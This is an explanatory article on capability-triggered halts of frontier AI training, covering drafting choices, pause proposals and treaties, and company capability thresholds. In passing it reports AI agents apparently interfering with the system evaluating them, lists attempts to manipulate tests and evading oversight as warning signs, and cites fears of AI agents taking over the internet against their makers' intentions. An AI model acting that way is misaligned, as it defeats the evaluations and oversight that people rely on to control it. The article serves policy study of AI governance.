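# Capability-triggered halts on frontier AI training

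## What is a capability-triggered halt on AI training?

A capability-triggered halt is an agreement to stop training the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems if a specified dangerous capability appears. The parties might be companies, governments or both. Training continues until someone with the authority to do so confirms that a system has the capability, for example the ability to guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. All the parties must then stop, including those whose own systems lack it. So far the idea exists mostly in proposals and in companies' promises about their own products. As of early December 2026, no international agreement of this kind appears to be in force.

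Anyone drafting such an agreement has to settle five things:

1. The condition, or capability trigger: what exactly a model must be able to do, in words precise enough that two strangers would agree whether it can.
2. The evidence: which tests count, who runs them, and what result is enough.
3. The declaring body: the person or institution whose finding puts the halt into effect.
4. The work that stops: which training, at which companies, how quickly, and what may carry on.
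5. The rule for ending the halt: a date, a proof of safety, or a new vote.

In a hypothetical case, four governments sign an agreement whose trigger is automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. A model meets the condition if it can finish, without human help, at least half of a set of research projects that would each take a skilled engineer a month. Two of the governments have AI institutes (public bodies that test advanced models), which hold 40 such projects, all unpublished so that no model can have seen the answers. A company called Meridian hands over its newest model. One institute counts 23 successes out of 40 and the other counts 19. With so few projects, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the two results are compatible, but the institutes can't tell whether the model's true success rate is above or below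 half. The drafters foresaw this and wrote that the higher result counts, because they reasoned that a test is more likely to miss an ability than to show one the model lacks.

After the 23 successes, a halt still needs the votes of five of the seven scientists on a panel appointed by the four governments. Meridian objects that its model had trained on near-copies of several projects, but the panel votes five to two for a halt. Within three days, every company in the four countries, including Meridian's rivals, must stop any training run meant to match or beat the best existing model. Customers can keep using models already on sale, and researchers can keep working with small ones. The halt lapses after six months unless the panel renews it. A company can resume training earlier if the panel accepts its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably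 safe in a given use.

Small changes in the drafting would have had large effects. Meridian would still be training if the lower result had counted. If the halt had lasted until five members voted to lift it, any three members could have kept it in place permanently.

### How companies build and test a frontier model

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model develops its foundational capabilities. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader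 scores the attempts, and training makes the successful actions more likely. Developers can repeat this stage many times on the same pretrained model. Frontier training covers both stages when the aim is to produce a model that matches or exceeds the current best.

The company next uses the model internally, often well before any customer sees it, and some of that use goes into building the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the maker of the Claude models was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The end point of that trend would be a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, which the company calls recursive self-improvement. A halt triggered only at public release would come too late for that danger, because the risky use happens inside the company. Anthropic has since announced an experimental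 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*.

To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers and AI institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something that could cause severe harm. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, contrasts practical tests with an ideal experiment on biological weapons, which would give determined novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and see who produced and released a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers either have volunteers carry out similar laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model chemistry and biology questions, which is quick. Most evaluations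 at the time used the quick method. Answering questions is easier than the real task, so a poor score is fair evidence that the model is far from the capability. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model has the capability, because it may know the textbook but be no help with laboratory work, or it may have memorised similar questions from its training data.

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Pretraining rewards good prediction in general, and developers do not program in specific skills such as hacking. They can forecast how well their next model will predict text much better than they can forecast which abilities it will have. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that even a finished model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, further training or more tools. Testers therefore put effort into elicitation,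 the attempt to bring out the most a model can do. Later improvements in technique can also add abilities. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

By the time testers confirm that a model has the triggering capability, the model already exists as a file that a thief could copy. Stopping training prevents a stronger successor but does not remove the existing one. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The safety margin is the distance between the capability level that triggers a halt and the level thought dangerous.

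Several other policies would also slow AI development but differ from a capability-triggered halt. An immediate moratorium would stop work on a given day, without requiring a finding about any model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes roughly this position for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. A fixed cap on training compute limits the number of calculations used to train a model. It is easier to police because a company knows before it starts how much computing it will use, but compute is only a proxy for danger, and as methods improve the same amount yields a more capable model. Under a licence system, each developer needs permission for each model. Anthropic's chief executive,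 Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar principle for American law, under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that tests showed to be too dangerous, as UA.News reports. Refusing a licence holds back one product, whereas a capability-triggered halt holds back everyone in the agreement. People with opposite forecasts can both sign such an agreement because it requires little beyond testing if the capability never appears. However, it works only if someone notices the capability in time.

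### From the six-month letter to "pacing"

The first widely known call for a stop had no capability trigger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, critics objected that a pause would hold back innovation and give the advantage to whoever ignored it. The Indian Express reported that others, including the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, thought the signatories were worrying about hypothetical future threats and neglecting present misuse. Of the five parts, the letter included a rough description of the work to stop and a minimum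 length. It did not name a dangerous ability whose appearance in a model might have persuaded sceptics.

Companies began supplying the missing condition in late 2023, when the first of them published their own capability thresholds. Under these if-then commitments, a model with capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and the company will delay if it does not. OpenAI's first framework, for instance, barred the company from developing a model further if it still rated the risk "critical" after safeguards. An if-then commitment is the closest thing to a capability-triggered halt, but it binds only the company that makes it, and that company judges for itself whether the condition holds.

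The practice spread at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The text of the commitments, reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment primer, also calls for input from trusted parties, including home governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary, however, and each company set its own thresholds. Karnofsky himself warned that such promises could not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In early 2026 Anthropic loosened its 2023 pledge to halt dangerous work, saying that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

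The problem of one company stopping while the others carry on shaped the 2026 calls for a way to slow AI development. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down. They conceded, the Los Angeles Times reported, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not say what should trigger a slowdown. One supporter warned, in a comment published with the letter, that a bad implementation could make things worse.

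On 12 September Amodei took up the word "pacing" in an essay. He proposed independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, joint limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with China. He also imagined checkpoints that a model would pass only if the proof of its alignment (that it reliably does what its makers intend) matched its capabilities. But The Indian Express quotes him as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk welcomed the essay.

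By the end of November the two leading companies had moved closer to a conditional stop but had not adopted one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but repeated that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic, his company, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, but it made that decision alone and not in response to any capability. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want common standards that require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations.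 Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If such standards became binding, a company without the safeguards would have to stop at the threshold, which is most of what a capability-triggered halt requires. The essay does not name a body that would decide when a company has reached a threshold.

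### The position in early December 2026

Governments have agreed to less than the companies have proposed. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (an executive order of the same day tells federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the accord as voluntary commitments on controls and audits, but adds that such commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum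 internal controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These auditors could one day supply the evidence for a halt, but none of the steps agreed so far specifies a capability that would oblige a company to stop training.

The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the same month. The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before Trump's November visit to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November,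 only days after Washington tightened its limits on chip exports. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate formal session of the dialogue by the deadline. Shared testing methods and a warning channel would be useful groundwork for a halt, since each side would need some reason to believe the other's results, but neither government has said it is working towards a halt.

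Britain's plan is more ambitious but has a longer timetable. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a tipping point, and he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four guardrails as human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and assurance that AI serves good ends. They do not include a halt, though the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham would need American support, and Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Burnham hopes countries will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping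 point*. In September Amodei had feared that a swarm of AI agents acting against their makers' intentions might take over the internet within six to twelve months, which would be before that summit.

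## Which agreements of this kind have been proposed?

Researchers have drafted most of the proposals so far, and the most detailed is one of the oldest. In September 2023, six months after the open letter, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, addressed what AI companies should do if a test found a dangerous capability. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that a company in that position should pause development, but they found little work on how several competitors could pause together.

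### A pause shared among companies

Their scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers receive word of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer locks the model down, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outside body overseeing the investigation.
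5. Work resumes when the developers reach a safety threshold.

The third step extends one company's halt to others training similar models. If the first company stopped alone, a rival training a similar model might well reach the same capability soon after. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "similar" to later research, but suggest comparing models by architecture, size, training data or compute. A broad definition could stop the whole industry each time, while a narrow one would let a competitor argue that its model was different enough to continue.

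During the pause, developers would stop current training runs, postpone planned ones, withhold the failed model and any like it, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research that might help others build such models. The two researchers are less sure that companies should stop doing the research. A company can restrict access to a model only while it keeps the model on its own servers, so developers that joined could not release the weights of frontier models for download.

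Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can enforce it. In the weakest, companies promise nothing, but outsiders expect them to publish their test results and pressure them to pause. In the second, the companies sign a contract that requires each one to hire outside testers, and to notify the others and pause if its model fails. The contract includes financial penalties for breaches and an independent arbitrator for disputes, but a company can still break it if it expects to earn more by carrying on than it would pay in penalties. In the third, all the companies hire the same auditor, which tests every frontier model, tells the other companies when one fails, and decides when they may resume. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing, and a regulator can investigate, impose fines and decide when the pause ends.

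Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, though they want legislation eventually. The auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company. But companies might hesitate to give a private organisation a power that could cost them billions of dollars. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett could also name only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals, now called METR.

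An agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products may be illegal. European Union law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act bans unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may reject the defence that an anticompetitive agreement serves the public. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not competition lawyers, suggest several ways to avoid the problem. Each company could make its own promise to pause without discussing it with the others. Companies could warn each other about a dangerous capability without mentioning their plans. An auditor or regulator could relay messages between companies, or governments could grant a limited exemption from competition law, as they have in other industries.

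The first two suggestions would weaken the scheme, since a company has less reason to stop if it cannot ask whether its rivals will. A legal duty to pause should avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

However, an American law, or a contract among American companies, would not bind Chinese companies. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown. Their reasons were that pauses would probably be short, that US export controls limited China's supply of advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. Several later proposals do not rely on that reasoning and would include China in the agreement.

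### Treaties between governments

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the agreements that researchers and campaigners had proposed since 2023 and outlined a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would be between states, and would have to include the United States and China to work. Ideally it would cover both civilian and military models, whether a company or a government built them.

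The first filter is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Most of the proposals in the review also start with a compute threshold, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk". Scholefield and colleagues would let AI institutes set and revise the threshold.

A developer that crosses the threshold can continue under audit. AI institutes or other public bodies would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with some access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The institutes could also demand a safety case. If they determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the states must ensure that its developer pauses. Accredited private firms could check the company's security and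 management, cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use, and an international body might carry out inspections.

Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. An institute could easily reach neither conclusion, for example if its test results were worrying but inconclusive, and the outline leaves open whether training would then continue. Institutes might also disagree. According to the review, they may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so each would probably have to accept the others' results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though five organisations did similar work.

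The duty to pause also covers only the model that the institutes have judged. A rival with a slightly weaker model could keep training until its own audit went badly, which makes the treaty closer to a licence system than to a halt that binds everyone. Another proposal in the review, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, has a wider prohibition. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI above one level of risk, and nobody could develop it above a second, "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control measures became available.

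Cass-Beggs and his co-authors chose a framework convention, in which states accept general duties first and negotiate the details later in protocols, as they did on climate change. This could suit a capability trigger, because governments could accept the principle of a halt before scientists had agreed how to define the capability. The risk is that states never agree on the details. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whom the review cites, recommend listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each.

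A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, also includes a capability trigger but relies mainly on compute limits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance to a new international agency, hand over the training code, give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, and supply copies of the partly trained model on request. If this monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, the agency can order a pause, which can cover a whole class of training runs and lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue.

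The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it would stop frontier training as companies now practise it before this clause could apply. The clause adds protection against smaller runs that turn out more capable than expected, for instance because training methods have improved. It is still a strong power on paper, because the same agency monitors the run, judges the result and issues the order, and the clause does not require a vote of the member states.

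### Red lines and if-then promises

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. They proposed that, until regulation was complete, each major company make detailed if-then commitments tied to specific red-line capabilities, and that independent experts scrutinise these commitments. Regulators could then draw on the best of them to write standards for everyone.

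Bengio and colleagues also argue that governments should have the power to halt the development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems, and be prepared to use it in response to worrying capabilities, until adequate protections are ready. Their plan would tighten safety requirements automatically, but it does not specify a test result that would oblige a government to order a halt. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. This makes a decision to stop easier, because a regulator need not first prove that a model is dangerous.

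Four researchers at Chinese universities co-wrote the paper. Two of them, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, had founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023. At these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. The first statement (IDAIS, 2023) called for mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models, and for procedures to shut down unsafe systems immediately. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing the following year, proposed red lines, beginning with autonomous replication or improvement, as a way for countries to coordinate.

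A red line forbids a kind of system, but it does not by itself require other developers to stop training. The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants wanted national AI safety authorities to agree on tripwires and contingency plans. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they also wanted early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before it crossed a red line. Such a threshold is close to a capability trigger with a safety margin. For it to trigger a halt, governments would still have to agree that training elsewhere must stop when one model crosses it.

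The most recent dialogue, held in London in April 2026, addressed more immediate dangers. Its statement warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, and it called on countries to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. This account comes from Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society", 2026).

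Other Chinese figures have argued for red lines. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, told the 2024 Seoul summit that countries urgently needed to agree on which risks the international community might find intolerable. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, supports *Red Lines*, an international appeal that Bengio and Russell also back. Negotiators could therefore start from dangers that scientists in both countries have already named. But these scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, so their support is only weak evidence that Beijing would accept a halt.

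### The calls of 2026

Anthropic argued in its June essay that a pause would achieve little unless several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions and could each verify that the others had stopped. One company could pause alone immediately, but this would mainly change who was in the lead. Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause if a reliable verification system existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

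This condition depends on competitors' behaviour rather than on capability. The essay accepts that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it proposes none of these. It offers research on verification and a series of discussions with policymakers and other companies. It cites the precedent of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked the destruction of each other's missiles. It acknowledges that such systems took decades to build and that there will not be that much time with AI.

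Critics questioned Anthropic's motive and its premise. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputed the claim that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. The remedy for a commercial motive is to keep companies from writing the rules, but if the premise is wrong, a halt triggered by recursive self-improvement might stop useful work without improving safety.

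In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact for two governments that do not trust each other. Washington and Beijing would need to recognise a few catastrophes that neither wants, but would not need to share views on privacy, censorship or military use. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She also thought it fair to ask whether the leading companies' concern served their competitive interests. She found that suspicion harder to sustain by September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about self-improving AI and OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

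Under Wagman's proposal, the two sides would agree in advance on warning signs. Her examples are rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing chip use, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what autonomous systems are doing. If the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before any model reaches it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that complying is the better strategy.

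Her trigger compares how fast capabilities and safeguards are progressing, so the parties would have to measure both. Some of her signs, such as a jump in chip use, are not capabilities. Outsiders might find such a jump easier to spot than a secret test result, but it would be a poorer guide to danger, since a company may need more chips simply because it has more customers.

### How the proposals compare

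| Proposal | Condition | Evidence | Who decides | What stops | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (Alaga and Schuett), shared-auditor version | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities; pass mark left open | The auditor's tests | The auditor | Training, release and published research on similar models at every participating company | The auditor's permission, once a safety threshold is met; level left open |
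| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | "Unacceptable risk" from a model above a compute threshold | Audits during development, possibly a safety case | AI institutes; states enforce | Development of that model | Not specified |
| *Science* paper (Bengio and colleagues) | "Worrying capabilities" | Evaluations and developers' safety cases | Governments | Development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems | "Adequate protections", not defined |
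| MIRI draft, pause clause | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviours in a monitored run | The agency's monitoring | The agency | That run, or a whole class of runs | The agency considers it safe |
| Anthropic's June call | Not specified | Checks that other developers have stopped | Not specified | Frontier development at companies in several countries | Not specified |
| Wagman's pact | A dangerous capability approaches faster than safeguards | Agreed warning signs; evaluators inside companies could help | The two governments agree on the signs in advance | Specified development steps | By implication, safeguards catching up |

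The detail these proposals most often leave out is the level of capability at which a halt begins. Alaga and Schuett leave it open, though they call it one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. Other authors use words such as "unacceptable" and "worrying", so two governments could sign the same text and still disagree about whether a test result obliged them to stop. The MIRI draft contains exact figures, but only for compute.

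The proposals give nearly as little detail about how a halt would end. Those that include a rule for this usually allow work to resume when someone considers it safe, without specifying what would show that it is. Most of the proposals name a kind of body to make the decision, but they give it little guidance for cases where its tests give conflicting results or its members disagree.

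## Which capabilities have been proposed as triggers?

Companies' own safety policies come closer than the treaty proposals to stating how much capability is too much. Their thresholds mostly concern six abilities: helping people make chemical or biological weapons, attacking computer systems, automating AI research, self-replication, evading human oversight, and mass persuasion. The companies wrote these thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, so a capability that meets one may not justify stopping training everywhere.

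### What makes a good trigger

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for choosing what he calls tripwires, the capabilities that would activate an if-then commitment:

1. The capability has a plausible route to harm. A model that had it, widely released without special safeguards, would add to the risks that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could be difficult. If a cheap fix exists, companies should simply apply it now.
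3. The potential damage is very large: a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The dollar figures need adjusting for a halt. Karnofsky's underlying principle is that safeguards should prevent more damage, on average, than they cost, counting the benefits people lose while they wait. If a capability creates a 5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected damage is $5 billion, and a company might reasonably spend that much on security. But a halt delays the next models of every company in the agreement, along with their medical and scientific uses, and could easily cost more than that. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion pandemic has an expected damage of $100 billion,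 which would justify a much more expensive response.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if the harm would be new compared with what 2021 tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. That last condition suits a halt, because people have less reason to stop in advance if they can repair the damage afterwards.

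For the fourth criterion, Karnofsky introduces the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that testers could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run, covering skills any model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still be less useful to a real attacker than to a volunteer, but testers have no harder test that could rule out the danger. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is present, and act. Negotiators could write a limit eval into a treaty instead of an adjective such as "unacceptable", so that disputes would be about a test result.

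Karnofsky calls his list a sketch and says none of the threats on it has yet had an in-depth public analysis. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Karnofsky proposes one tripwire for a model that can guide a non-expert in making a basic weapon capable of mass casualties, and another for a model that can raise modest state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts. Few people know how to make such weapons and even fewer want to, but the fear is that a model will give the knowledge to anyone who has the motive. Karnofsky estimates the possible damage at trillions of dollars, based on a comparison with Covid-19.

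The companies make a similar distinction. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

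Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two conditions for its novel weapons threshold. The model must let a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the resulting weapon must be one that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a vaguer threshold, which is help to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

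Testers can measure this capability fairly well if they have the time and money for laboratory studies. They can also put a human expert in the model's place and let only some novices chat with the expert, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes. Comparing the two groups shows whether remote advice helps at all and where novices get stuck, and the transcripts provide realistic questions to put to a model. For state programmes, Karnofsky points to the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

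The baseline for comparison is harder to settle. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore count as a large help at one company and a smaller one at another. The danger also depends on society's other defences. The same model would be less dangerous if suppliers of synthetic DNA screened every order effectively.

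### Offensive cyber operations

A model that is expert at hacking could help a second-tier state disable power or water plants, or give criminals many new ways to break into computers. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Karnofsky thinks annual losses could reach tens of billions of dollars if the tools behind such attacks became common and defenders could not keep up, but he considers the case for very high damages weaker for hacking than for some other capabilities on his list.

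A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". Google asks whether a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe harm, but does not state how many attacks or how much help.

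This is probably the easiest of the six capabilities to measure, because the software's maintainers can check whether a model has found a working way into a system. Karnofsky suggests a limit eval in which security professionals use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part. The parties would still have to define "many" and "hardened", and judge how much damage an attacker could do with the flaws, since a break-in is only one step in a large attack.

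### Automated AI research

When Karnofsky wrote, the top research teams at the leading AI companies had at most a few hundred people each. If a model could replace them, many copies could run at once, which he thinks might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. AI could then improve faster than anyone could test it or build safeguards, and a lead of a few months could become a decisive advantage for one company or country. Such models might also develop dangerous goals of their own as training methods changed quickly. Karnofsky calls the most extreme of these risks speculative and highly debatable.

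OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test for this capability by checking whether AI can do the researchers' work and whether progress has accelerated, but they disagree about almost every detail.

| Company | Doing the researchers' work | Accelerating progress | Company's planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical threshold | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | One model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
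| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, plausibly because of automation | Stronger security, monitoring of internal AI development, and published risk reports with outside review |
| Google | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

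Meeting either test is enough at OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google treats the two as separate thresholds. Google's wording is ambiguous because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year larger computers and better methods each make training three times more effective, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, a year brings two years' growth, and the gain is 9 × 9, or 81 times. On the same assumption, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times.

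A company progressing at three times the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but fallen well short of OpenAI's speed threshold. Whether it had crossed Google's would depend on how "substantially" is read. A model that did all the researchers' work at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines for speed. OpenAI uses progress in 2024, while Anthropic requires double both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.

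It is difficult to measure how much AI accelerates AI research. Developers can test models on engineering tasks, such as those in RE-Bench, but real research can take months to show whether an idea was good. Anyone measuring acceleration has to wait for it to happen, then separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and chips. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it had to clarify that it meant doubling the rate of AI progress, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

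Much of the evidence is also inside the companies. Google says it may use information about how much AI has accelerated Google's own research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put more effort into such research than it does. It expects the acceleration to come from several models built into its researchers' working methods, so a test of a single model could miss it. An outside inspector would need access to those methods as well as to the model.

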